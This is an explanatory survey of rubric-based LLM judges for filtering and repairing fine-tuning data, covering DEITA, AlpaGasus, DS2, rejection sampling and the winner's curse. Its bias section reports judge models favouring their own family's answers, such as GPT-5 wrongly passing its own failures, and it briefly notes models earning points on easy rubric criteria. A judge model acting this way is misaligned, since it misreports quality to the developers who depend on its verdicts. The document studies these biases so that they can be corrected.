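*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict from the same Qwen3 models: having the model write it, comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", and applying a linear classifier to the model's activations. The table shows how well each method reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers, measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

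| Judge's parameters | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The classifier on the smallest model outperformed the written verdicts of the largest. Part of this advantage comes from training the classifier on GPT-4o's verdicts for 1,000 questions, while the other two methods had no such training. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on such verdicts, the score of its written verdicts rose to 0.708 on science. On a second dataset with more uniform rubrics, its written verdicts were more accurate than the classifier, at 0.902 against 0.875. The classifier needs little data, however, and reached 0.805 with 100 training questions.

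The classifier's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on a larger set that included answers by two other models, so a developer who uses it for filtering has to check it again after changing the teacher. Another weakness is that it reproduces GPT-4o's judgments rather than people's. In an audit of 100 answers from the second dataset, members of the research team agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the weighted criteria, and most disagreements were about things like completeness and clarity.

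The model trained by reinforcement learning with the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier as its reward reached a rubric score of 0.643. Using written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter judge as the reward gave a score of 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The classifier built on the 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it scored only 0.506. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers therefore imperfectly predicts how useful it is in training.

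In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested activation classifiers as filters for SFT. Their method, INSPECTOR, uses five general criteria for worked solutions: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, graded solutions from 1 to 5 on each criterion. They then trained classifiers on the activations of small models to predict these grades. The classifiers reached an F1 of only about 50–60% when predicting the exact grade, but 80–90% when predicting whether it was at least 4, and filtering requires only the second prediction.

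For the SFT experiment, the researchers used the Qwen3-1.7B classifiers, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and Llama-2-7B-Chat as the student. Each solution received one point for each criterion it passed, and the student trained on the best 10% of solutions, then the best 20%, and so on. The researchers repeated this with DeepSeek-V3's own grades and with a random order, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions.

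The activation classifiers did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, and both generally beat random selection, although random selection sometimes matched them at intermediate sizes. Performance rose at first, fell as weaker solutions were added, and rose again as the set grew. All three methods use the same data at 100%, so filtering can only help below that point. The experiment supports using activation classifiers as a lower-compute substitute for a large judge on problems with definite answers. It did not measure instruction following, and because DeepSeek-V3 supplied the labels, the classifiers may have learned its errors.

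### Earlier attempts to correct the ratings

Before rubrics with separate verdicts became common, researchers tried to improve single grades. In March 2024, Chen and Mueller compared two scores in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The first was a Likert score, in which GPT-3.5 graded each training answer from 1 to 5. The second was a confidence score, which depended on how well the training answer agreed with several answers that GPT-3.5 generated, and on the model's reported certainty that the training answer was good.

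They corrupted 20% of the answers in three datasets, kept half of each dataset by one of the scores or at random, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each half. The table gives the accuracy:

| Half kept | Questions on Wikipedia articles | Emails | Reading with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.9 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
| Highest Likert scores | 78.4 | 39.7 | 73.0 |
| Highest confidence scores | 81.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

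Confidence scores gave the best results on two datasets and Likert scores on one. On the emails, the half chosen by Likert scores did worse than the random half. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since training on all the corrupted arithmetic data gave 56.8, over 8 points less than training on a random half of it, which should contain the same share of errors. The gains of more than 15 points on the Wikipedia questions are harder to attribute to chance. However, the planted errors there were random sentences from the article, which are probably easier to spot than the mistakes in ordinary training data.

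In October 2024, Pang, Wei and colleagues, in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, presented DS2, which estimates a judge's pattern of errors without any human labels. It assumes that examples with very similar content deserve the same grade. If a judge gives two such neighbours a 5 and a 2, at least one grade is wrong. Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of examples that deserve grade *k*, and *T*<sub>ki</sub> the probability that the judge gives them grade *i*. The chance that two neighbours receive grades *i* and *j* is then

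$$P(i,j) = \sum_k p_k\,T_{ki}\,T_{kj}$$

DS2 counts how often each combination occurs among pairs and groups of three, then solves for *p* and *T*. The *T* values form the score transition matrix, which shows, for instance, how often the judge gives a 5 to an example that deserves a 3.

The matrix describes the whole pool, so DS2 needs another step to find the individual errors. Suppose the judge gave 8% of the pool a 5, but only 6% deserve a 5, and the judge recognises 80% of those. By Bayes' rule, the share of 5s that are correct is 0.8 × 0.06 / 0.08, or 60%. DS2 would treat the other 40% as errors, choosing the examples whose grades agree least with their neighbours'. It moves their grades towards the neighbours' grade, with a safeguard against lowering too many good examples to the most common grade.

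Pang and colleagues had three language models each rate a pool of 300,000 examples. For each set of ratings, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 selected examples, with and without first correcting the ratings, and averaged its scores on five tests of knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and multilingual ability. Correction raised the average from 59.2 to 60.2 with a Llama model's ratings, from 60.2 to 61.4 with GPT-4o-mini's, and from 60.7 to 61.1 with a Mistral model's. Random selection gave 57.4 and the full pool 57.7. Most of the gain over random selection therefore didn't depend on correction, and some of it may come from DS2's preference for unusual examples, which applied with and without correction.

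DS2's assumption that similar examples deserve similar scores fails when a small change makes an answer wrong. Two solutions that differ in one digit are close neighbours, yet one may deserve a 5 and the other a 1. DS2 also cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes on all similar examples, because their scores then agree.

Newer work splits the grade into separate criteria and corrects errors by using several judges or a small number of labels. When Pombal and colleagues had five judges from different model families vote on each IFEval criterion, the majority vote was at least as accurate as each judge alone. Cao and colleagues needed only 256 labels per dataset to fit attribute weights that improved all four judges they tested. Fine-tuning the judges on the same labels helped less.

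### Bias towards long answers and towards the judge's own family

Unlike random errors, which add noise to the training set, a judge's bias pushes the student in one direction. The best-known bias is a preference for long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, compares their choices with those of people. This comparison matters because people often prefer longer answers too, sometimes with good reason. GPT-4o-mini favoured the longer answer by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured it slightly less. When people saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases.

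*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no advantage for longer answers when judges graded against a rubric, since the longest answers scored no higher than good short ones. Rubrics may well reduce length bias, but a rubric that only awards points can also reward length, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and never lowers the score. A word limit or a criterion that penalizes irrelevant material counteracts this.

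Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model or related models. Pombal and colleagues measured how often judges marked criteria as met when the answer had failed them. They divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the self-preference was statistically clear for only two.

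On programming tasks the effect was far larger for some judges. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right. When answers were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, which suggests that the effect is at most only partly due to a strong model's mistakes being harder to spot.

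HealthBench's criteria are more subjective and nobody knows the true verdicts, so the reference was the majority verdict of five judges. Relative to that reference, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model raised its own by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no such bias. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and criteria that deduct points, and weaker on criteria about following instructions.

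*Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with answer length, but correcting for length hardly changed the preference of GPT and Claude judges for their own families. Showing the judge a rubric does not necessarily remove this preference either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers without knowing who wrote them. They placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Their preference for their own answers was 1.22 positions when they were given five criteria and 1.26 when they were given none.

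*Grading Needs a Rubric* again reports the opposite. One of its judges, 5.6 Luna, gave its own answers 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. But the study used only one model from each family, so it cannot separate favouritism from real differences in quality. The conflicting results could also reflect the judging task, since Pombal and colleagues found the bias much stronger when judges compared answers directly than when they gave separate rubric verdicts.

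For SFT, the risk from self-preference is greatest when the judge and the teacher come from the same model family. If several teachers supply answers, a biased judge selects too many from its own family. If there is only one teacher, the bias lets too many of its faulty answers pass the threshold. Li and colleagues ran this risk in RubricHub, where GPT-5.1 wrote the SFT answers and the judge, gpt-oss-120B, was also an OpenAI model. Using a judge from another family avoids the problem at no extra cost. A committee of judges from several families reduces it, although in experiments by Pombal and colleagues some self-preference remained even after a majority vote.

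## Selecting examples from an existing dataset

The simplest use of the scores is to train on the best examples in an existing dataset. The developer scores every prompt and answer and keeps either everything above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples. The developer then checks that the selection still covers the tasks the model needs to do, trains on it, and compares the result with a random control, which is a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples from the dataset.

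Developers often run several filters in a row. The pipeline in NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a technical report on a Korean reasoning model, includes format checks (such as whether code compiles), a language filter, model judges and a difficulty filter. Running the checks that need the least compute first reduces the number of calls to the judges.

### A threshold: AlpaGasus

A threshold sets a minimum quality, so the number of examples kept depends on the pool. In the AlpaGasus study, Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 out of 5 after looking at the distribution of ChatGPT's grades, which came in half-point steps. This kept 9,229 of the 52,002 examples, while a threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000. A developer who wanted 20,000 would have had to choose the rest from roughly 30,000 examples graded 4.0.

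Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade accuracy, but the published grades also reflect other qualities, such as comprehensiveness. One prompt from Dolly, a human-written dataset, asks for a list of at least seven crops grown in California. The answer lists seven, but ChatGPT gave it a 4 because the list could have been more comprehensive. ChatGPT gave a 4.5 to an Alpaca answer that lists non-alcoholic drinks and includes milkshakes twice. Chen and colleagues kept only answers graded 4.5 or higher in both datasets, so they dropped the crops answer and kept the drinks answer. The crops answer would have passed a yes-or-no criterion such as "lists at least seven crops grown in California".

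Despite such grades, the filter worked well on the measures they used. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets. The models trained on the filtered examples beat those trained on the full dataset on all four. Three people also compared the larger models' answers to 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered examples won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

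A random control is necessary here because the two training runs differed in length. With three passes over the data in batches of 128, the smaller model received about 216 updates on the filtered set and about 1,219 on the full set. The shorter run could have produced a better model for reasons unrelated to data quality. But a model trained on 9,000 random examples did clearly worse than the one trained on the filtered set, so the grades did contribute to the improvement.

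The filter also discarded useful data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 when fine-tuned on random examples, 38.8 on filtered ones and 40.9 on the full dataset. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores ranked in the same order.

### A budget: DEITA and the length baseline

A developer can set a budget, which is a fixed number of examples, and fill it with the best available. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called DEITA, usually with a budget of 6,000 examples.

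Choosing a fixed number of examples requires scores fine enough to rank them, but ChatGPT tends to give most answers similar scores when it scores them one at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore had it rewrite the answers to 2,000 Alpaca prompts five times, each time making them more helpful, relevant, detailed and creative. ChatGPT then scored all six versions of each answer together. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these scores and used it to rate the whole pool. They built a second scorer for prompt complexity in the same way, with ChatGPT adding constraints or reasoning steps to the prompts.

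DEITA multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool by the product and goes down the list. It skips an example if it is too similar to one already chosen, and stops at 6,000. Similarity here means the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the two examples, with a limit of 0.9. (The paper calls this quantity a distance, but the rule only protects variety if it limits similarity.)

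To test the quality scores alone, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 6,000 examples selected in different ways. They used two pools. The better one has about 300,000 examples from the training data of leading open models of the time. The weaker one has 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly and two other datasets, and contains more repetition and more poor answers. The table gives the scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10:

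| Selection of 6,000 examples | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's single grade, from 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA's quality score, from 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's quality score, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

On the weaker pool, choosing the longest answers gained 0.72 over random selection and choosing by quality score gained 0.74, so a developer could have sorted the answers by length and skipped the scorer. On the better pool, choosing by length gained only 0.10, while choosing by quality score gained 0.35.

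Long answers are not necessarily good answers. MT-Bench relies on a model judge, and such judges often favour length. DEITA's scorer was also trained on rewrites that added detail at every step, so it may partly measure length too. But if selecting examples with a rubric works no better than selecting the longest answers, the rubric has not justified the extra work. The longest answers are therefore a useful second control, alongside a random selection.

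The single grade did worse than random selection on both pools. To save money, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT grade only 50,000 random examples from each pool, which left fewer to choose from. This restriction can't fully explain the result, because DEITA's quality score did better under it. Pool size does matter for DEITA, though. On the better pool, selecting by its quality score matched random selection when there were 50,000 examples to choose from, and beat it only when there were 300,000, of which the developer kept just 2%.

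The figures for the weaker pool are also uncertain. Random selection of 6,000 examples from that pool scored 4.93 in one test and 4.34 in a separate test of the variety check. If the two runs had the same set-up, chance alone can change the score by almost as much as the best selection methods did. For the better pool, the two random results were nearly the same, at 5.84 and 5.82.

The complete DEITA method, which selects for quality, complexity and variety, scored 6.46 on MT-Bench with the better pool. On AlpacaEval it reached 77.1%, compared with 73.9% for random selection. The gap was larger with Mistral-7B as the base model and 10,000 examples, where DEITA scored 7.32 on MT-Bench and random selection scored 5.89. DEITA needed only 3,000 examples to match training on all 300,000. As the number of selected examples increased, its score rose and then fell.

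### Why strict filters lose whole kinds of task

AlpaGasus's model was weaker at coding than at most other skills. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the filter, which removed 88.16% of the examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, compared with 82.25% of all examples. This left 85 of 718 coding examples. At the average removal rate, 127 would have remained, so most of the loss came from how much the filter removed overall, and a smaller part from its higher removal rate for code.

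The weakness appeared in GPT-4's grades but not on HumanEval, a test that runs the code a model writes. There, the smaller model scored 12.2 after filtering and 11.7 with the full data, a difference of less than one problem out of 164. It is unclear how much coding ability the model lost, but filtering in general carries this risk.

A strict threshold magnifies small differences in grades between kinds of task. Suppose grades for essays and for code both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but grades for code are half a standard deviation lower. This could happen because the code is worse or because the judge grades it more harshly. A threshold at the essay average keeps 50% of the essays and 31% of the code. A threshold two standard deviations higher keeps 2.3% of the essays and 0.6% of the code. The ratio between these percentages rises from 1.6 to almost 4.

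DEITA skips near-duplicates, but this does little to stop a selection from leaving out whole types of task, because a set of 6,000 essays can be varied and still contain no code. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) applied DEITA to a pool made from eight datasets, and two of them supplied most of the selection.

Their own method sets the share of each kind of task before using any scores. A small classifier sorts the prompts into seven categories: mathematics, coding, text generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and information extraction. Each category gets a quota of examples. The method groups the category's examples by similarity into that many clusters and takes the highest-scoring example from each. If that example scores too low, the method instead takes the highest-scoring example left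 in the category.

Since examples compete only within their category, each category can have its own way of measuring quality. For mathematics, a model checks every step of the solution, and the weakest step determines the score. For code, a model judges whether the program is correct and writes an improved version, and the score is higher the less it had to change. For text generation and brainstorming, a model lists the constraints in the prompt, and a program or a judge checks each one. If the prompt has *n* constraints and the answer meets *k* of them, the score is

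$$q = k \cdot \frac{k}{n}$$

This formula favors prompts with many constraints as well as answers that meet them, so an answer that meets four out of five constraints scores 3.2, while one that meets all three of its constraints scores only 3. A developer who wants to teach strict compliance should therefore first remove every answer with *k* < *n* and use the formula only to rank the rest.

Mirza and colleagues multiplied each example's quality score by an estimate of its difficulty and selected 100,000 of 707,000 examples. They fine-tuned five base models with between 1.7 and 10 billion parameters and tested them on 13 benchmarks. On average, their selection beat random selection, the longest answers, DEITA and the full pool, although the full pool was better for two of the five models. On MT-Bench, which they ran only with Mistral-7B, their method tied with random selection.

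Quotas helped less when the pool was unbalanced. Mirza and colleagues selected 25,000 examples from a pool of 366,000, nearly all from two categories. Their method restored the balance between categories but did not improve the model, and random selection did very slightly better. This is probably because the method had few candidates for the rare categories and had to include poor ones to fill the quotas. They tried only one such pool, so the result may not generalize.

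### A filter with mixed results

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, isolated the effect of a threshold at a much larger scale. They turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. A 3.8-billion-parameter judge model graded each pair from 1 (the answer is irrelevant) to 5 (the answer addresses the query without vague, repetitive or unnecessary content). They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on pairs from two collections of documents, with and without a filter that kept only pairs graded 4 or higher.

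| Test | Smaller collection, unfiltered | Smaller collection, filtered | Larger collection, unfiltered | Larger collection, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (% correct) | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MixEval-Hard (% correct) | 20.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Wins in direct comparison (%) | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 61.4 |

MixEval combines questions from many knowledge and reasoning tests. In MT-Bench-101, a judge grades answers to open-ended requests. In the direct comparison, a judge picked the better of the two models' answers to each AlpacaEval prompt.

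Patel and colleagues conclude that filtering improves performance overall, but the table supports this only in part. The filter raised the MT-Bench-101 score on both collections, as expected, since the rubric describes relevant and concise answers and MT-Bench-101 grades answers as a whole. Correctness on MixEval hardly changed. The drop on MixEval-Hard was ten questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. In the direct comparison, the filtered model did better on the larger collection and the unfiltered model did better on the smaller one.

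These models learned only from instruction pairs, without pretraining, so the experiment differs from ordinary SFT. They also had to learn facts from those pairs, and a filter for well-formed answers does little to select for facts.

### Repairing examples instead of deleting them

A discarded example may contain a useful prompt with a poor answer, or a good answer with one fault. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) argues for revising such examples instead of deleting them, citing AlpaGasus's coding results.

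Seventeen language experts examined 6,000 Alpaca examples on nine dimensions. Their rubric caps the total score at 40 points out of 100 for an unsafe answer, and at 80 for an answer with a basic fault, such as a factual error or a missed word limit. An answer can earn the last 20 points only for richness and warmth. Good style therefore can't make up for a wrong answer, as it could if the score were a weighted sum.

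The experts found faults in 46.8% of the examples and rewrote about 2,300. The work on these 6,000 examples took 129 person-days, so having experts revise the entire dataset would have been very expensive. Liu, Tao and colleagues instead trained a model, CoachLM, on the pairs of original and revised examples and used it to revise the full Alpaca dataset. This raised the share of high-quality examples from 17.7% to 78.9%. A model trained on the revised dataset beat the other Alpaca variants on all four test sets.

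Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, used explicit rules for the repairs. They started with 300,932 examples, graded by GPT-4o-mini and corrected with the DS2 method. The 123,786 examples with a corrected grade of 0 to 2 formed the pool for repair. Their method merges related or complementary examples into new ones in four steps:

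1. It groups similar examples, picks representatives and leaves out code, tables and other material that depends on its exact format.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the key terms of two examples, decides how their subjects are related and writes a new prompt and answer that combine them.
3. GPT-4o-mini checks whether the new example covers the key terms, has a clear question with enough context, and contains a direct answer. Each failed check triggers a ready-made repair instruction for the next attempt.
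4. A similar cycle revises the answer alone, to make it direct and free of irrelevant material.

Each cycle allows three repair attempts. If none passes every check, the method keeps the attempt with the fewest failures, so a repaired example may still fail some of the criteria.

The method produced 54,888 examples. Yang, Li and colleagues compared them with selections of the same size from the low-scoring pool. The table gives the average over five tests of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual reading:

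| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All low-scoring examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random selection from them | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| AlpaGasus's method | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| DEITA | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Longest answers | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| LESS, which selects by estimated influence on the model | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Rewriting examples one by one | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Merging examples without the rules | 45.6 | 51.9 |
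| Rule-guided reconstruction | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| All high-scoring examples (131,247) | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full dataset | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Reconstruction had the highest average with both models. With Llama, it beat selecting the longest answers by only 0.4 points, a lead that means little because the reconstruction figure averages two training runs and the other comes from a single run. With Mistral, selecting the longest answers gave the worst result in the table, so the length baseline can be unreliable.

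The comparison with selection also favors repair more than it seems to, because all the selection methods had to choose from examples that had already received low grades. A developer would normally apply them to the whole dataset. The high-scoring set is closer to what a filter would produce, and reconstruction beat it by 1.9 and 1.4 points with fewer than half as many examples. The main comparison doesn't include the high-scoring and repaired examples combined, which is probably what a developer would want to use.

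When a strong model rewrote examples one by one, the closest equivalent to CoachLM, both fine-tuned models did worse than with random selection. They also did worse when it merged examples without the rules. Adding the rules raised the scores for merged data by 6.6 and 5.5 points, but that step includes analyzing subjects and choosing a merging strategy as well as the checks, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the criteria.

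Yang, Li and colleagues inspected 30 reconstructed examples and found that only 14 met all five of their quality criteria, which makes the result harder to explain. The questions were clear in 28 examples, but the answers were faithful and consistent in only 18. If this small sample is typical, the model improved despite learning from many flawed answers. The researchers acknowledge that the merged data may have helped by changing the mix of tasks. None of the five tests measures instruction following in the narrow sense.

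### Choosing between a threshold, a budget and repair

A threshold suits criteria that an example must meet to be worth imitating. If the prompt about the blue sky allows 120 words, an answer of 130 teaches the model to ignore the limit, so it should be removed even when examples are scarce. When a judge rather than code assigns the score, it is safer to set a separate threshold for each kind of task and count the remaining examples before training.

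If the pool is very large and most of its examples are acceptable, a budget is more practical than a threshold, because the scores only have to rank the examples, not set a minimum standard. A budget also makes it easy to compare the selection with random examples or the longest answers. Developers should try several budgets, since DEITA's results eventually fell as its budget grew. In a poor pool, filling the budget means including bad examples. The two methods work well together, with a threshold for explicit requirements followed by a quota for each kind of task.

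Repair is most useful for rare tasks, where a filter would leave too few examples, and for faults that are small and easy to check. For example, a program can confirm that the 130-word answer has been cut to 120 words. Judging by the audit, repairs that require new facts or merge several sources are riskier, so repaired examples should meet the same threshold as the others before they enter the training set. If the prompt is good but the answer can't be repaired, the developer can keep the prompt and have a teacher model write new answers.

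## Generating several answers and keeping the best

In rejection sampling, a teacher model writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer scores them against the prompt's rubric and trains on the best. This gives the developer more answers to choose from than an ordinary dataset, which usually has one per prompt.

For the SFT stage of RubricHub, Li and colleagues drew prompts at random from their collection and had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each. If *S*<sub>k</sub> is the rubric score of answer *a*<sub>k</sub>, the answer they kept was

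$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a_k}\,\{\,S_k : S_k > 0.6\,\}$$

If no answer scored above 0.6, they dropped the prompt. They trained the student for three passes on the resulting 30,000 examples. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would by itself keep every prompt, but adding a threshold removes the prompts that the teacher handles worst, even if the student has most to learn from them.

### Three answers about the sky

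Suppose the teacher writes three answers to the blue-sky prompt, each of which misses one criterion:

| Answer | Unmet criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Tiny bits of gas in the air scatter blue light in every direction, like balls in a pinball machine, while red light mostly goes straight on." | Does not contain "scatter" (3 points) | 11/14, or 0.79 |
| B: "The sky is like a giant mirror. It shows us the blue of the sea." | Correct cause (5 points) | 9/14, or 0.64 |
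| C: "Sunlight holds every colour. Red light goes almost straight through the air, but blue light bounces off tiny bits of gas in all directions, so it reaches your eyes from the whole sky." | Everyday comparison (1 point) | 13/14, or 0.93 |

All three answers pass a threshold of 0.6, and the developer adds C to the training set. C's fault does little harm, since the prompt didn't require a comparison. Without C, the developer would keep A, and the student would learn from an answer that breaks an explicit rule. If B were the only answer, the student would learn a false explanation.

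A threshold of 0.8 excludes A and B only because this rubric is short. In RubricHub's 228-point rubric for the patient with the red foot, an answer that misses a 10-point criterion can still score 0.96. To enforce a single criterion in a long rubric, the developer has to make it required. If *R* is the set of required criteria and τ the threshold, an answer is eligible only if

$$b_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \in R \quad\text{and}\quad S \geq \tau$$

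For the blue-sky prompt, the developer could require an answer to stay within the word limit, avoid the banned word and give the correct cause. Only C meets all three criteria. If the teacher hasn't written C, the developer drops the prompt or asks for more answers.

Several studies of reinforcement learning adopted similar rules. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so meeting additional criteria can't make up for the failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives the points for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Without this rule, a model can earn points for easy criteria without meeting the one that matters.

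*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for instruction following. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion gave an overall score of 58.1, rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mix gave 55.7. The difference may be smaller in rejection sampling because the teacher isn't trained on its scores and so can't learn to earn easy points, although selection still favours answers that happen to earn them.

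Requiring every criterion can reject good answers when the judge makes mistakes, but generating several answers per prompt makes it more likely that at least one passes. In the earlier example with 20 criteria, a flawless answer had a 36% chance of passing. If all six answers to a prompt are flawless and the judge's errors are independent, at least one passes for 93% of prompts. Even so, requiring only what the prompt demands and using the other criteria for ranking rejects fewer good answers.

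### How much of RubricHub's gain came from the teacher

The table shows how Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, performed after each kind of training, along with the version that Qwen's own developers trained to follow instructions:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 49.5 | 16.4 | 22.8 |
| SFT on the selected answers | 80.0 | 21.4 | 44.4 |
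| Reinforcement learning alone | 85.0 | 37.1 | 66.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 51.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen's own version, without extended reasoning | 85.6 | 28.2 | 46.7 |

SFT raised the score on IFEval, which tests well-known kinds of requirement, by 30.5 points. It raised the score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar ones, by only 5.0 points, or 15 of 300 prompts. The student still scored below Qwen's own version on all three tests.

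SFT helped more before reinforcement learning than on its own. On IFBench, adding SFT before reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, almost three times what SFT added to the base model.

The table doesn't compare SFT and reinforcement learning on equal terms. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 30,000 mixed examples, but they ran reinforcement learning separately for each subject, for up to five passes over that subject's share of about 110,000 prompts. They report that reinforcement learning beat SFT, and SFT beat the base model, across all domains, but their results contain exceptions. On a creative writing test, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.9 after SFT and 62.9 after reinforcement learning. SFT also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.2 to 34.7.

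None of these results isolates the rubric's contribution. A base model has had little training in answering requests, so training on almost any GPT-5.1 answers would probably raise its scores. The main experiment lacks a control model trained on one randomly chosen GPT-5.1 answer per prompt.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues varied the number of answers generated per prompt and kept the best one. Going from 1 answer to 12 raised the average rubric score of the kept answers from 63.45 to 79.51 and the student's HealthBench score from 43.61 to 48.81. If the student was the 14-billion-parameter model, which started at 22.8, training on a single answer per prompt added 20.8 points and choosing the best of 12 added another 5.2. The teacher's answers would then account for about four fifths of the improvement and the rubric for one fifth.

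This division is an estimate, because Li and colleagues don't name the base model or the threshold for this experiment. The base model is more likely to be the larger one, which scored 44.4 with six answers per prompt in the main experiment, within the range of 43.61 to 48.81. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.4, below the result for one answer.

They probably didn't apply the threshold of 0.6. It would have removed every answer scoring 60 or less, so with one answer per prompt, an average score of 63.45 would require nearly all the remaining answers to score just above 60. The experiment therefore tests choosing the best answer to each prompt, not discarding prompts without a good answer.

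The main result of 44.4 is also only 0.8 points above the result for a single answer. If the two experiments used similar data, choosing among six answers and applying a threshold helped very little. But the data may well have differed, since the main training set covered many subjects. This experiment measured only health answers, so the rubric's share of the 30.5-point gain on IFEval is unknown.

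### Why the highest score overstates quality

The kept answers improved by 16 points on the rubric, but some of that improvement is scoring error. An answer can score high because it is good, because the judge overrated it, or both. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several answers is therefore more likely to keep one the judge overrated than one it underrated.

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which an item is worth the same to every bidder and the winner is the one who overestimated its value most. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies it to choosing among candidates with measured scores. Suppose the scores of the answers to one prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let λ be the scores' reliability, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. On average, the best of *N* scores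 exceeds the mean score by σ*m*<sub>N</sub>, and this excess has two parts:

$$\sigma m_N = \underbrace{\lambda\,\sigma m_N}_{\text{real gain}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\,\sigma m_N}_{\text{error}}$$

Here *m*<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.27 for six and 1.63 for twelve. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and notes that the extreme case is a set of equally good items. Then λ is 0 and the whole excess is error.

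If RubricHub's scores behaved this way, a 16-point rise from generating 12 answers would imply a standard deviation of about 10 points. Six answers would give 78% of that rise, so doubling to 12 would add only the other 22%. If the scores had a reliability of 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, about 11 of the 16 points would be real improvement and 5 would be scoring error.

The highest-scoring answer is still the best guess if the judge's errors are equally large for all answers. But a score threshold gives less protection against false answers as the number of answers grows. Suppose all the teacher's answers say that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and explain this in simple words with an everyday comparison. If the judge wrongly accepts the false cause 10% of the time, independently for each answer, the chance that at least one false explanation scores 14/14 is 10%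 with one answer, 47% with six and 72% with twelve.

Making the correct cause a required criterion doesn't help here, because that is the criterion the judge misjudges. It is safer to have a different judge check the chosen answer. If the second judge also accepts the false cause 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the chance of accepting an answer with the false cause when choosing from six falls to about 5%.

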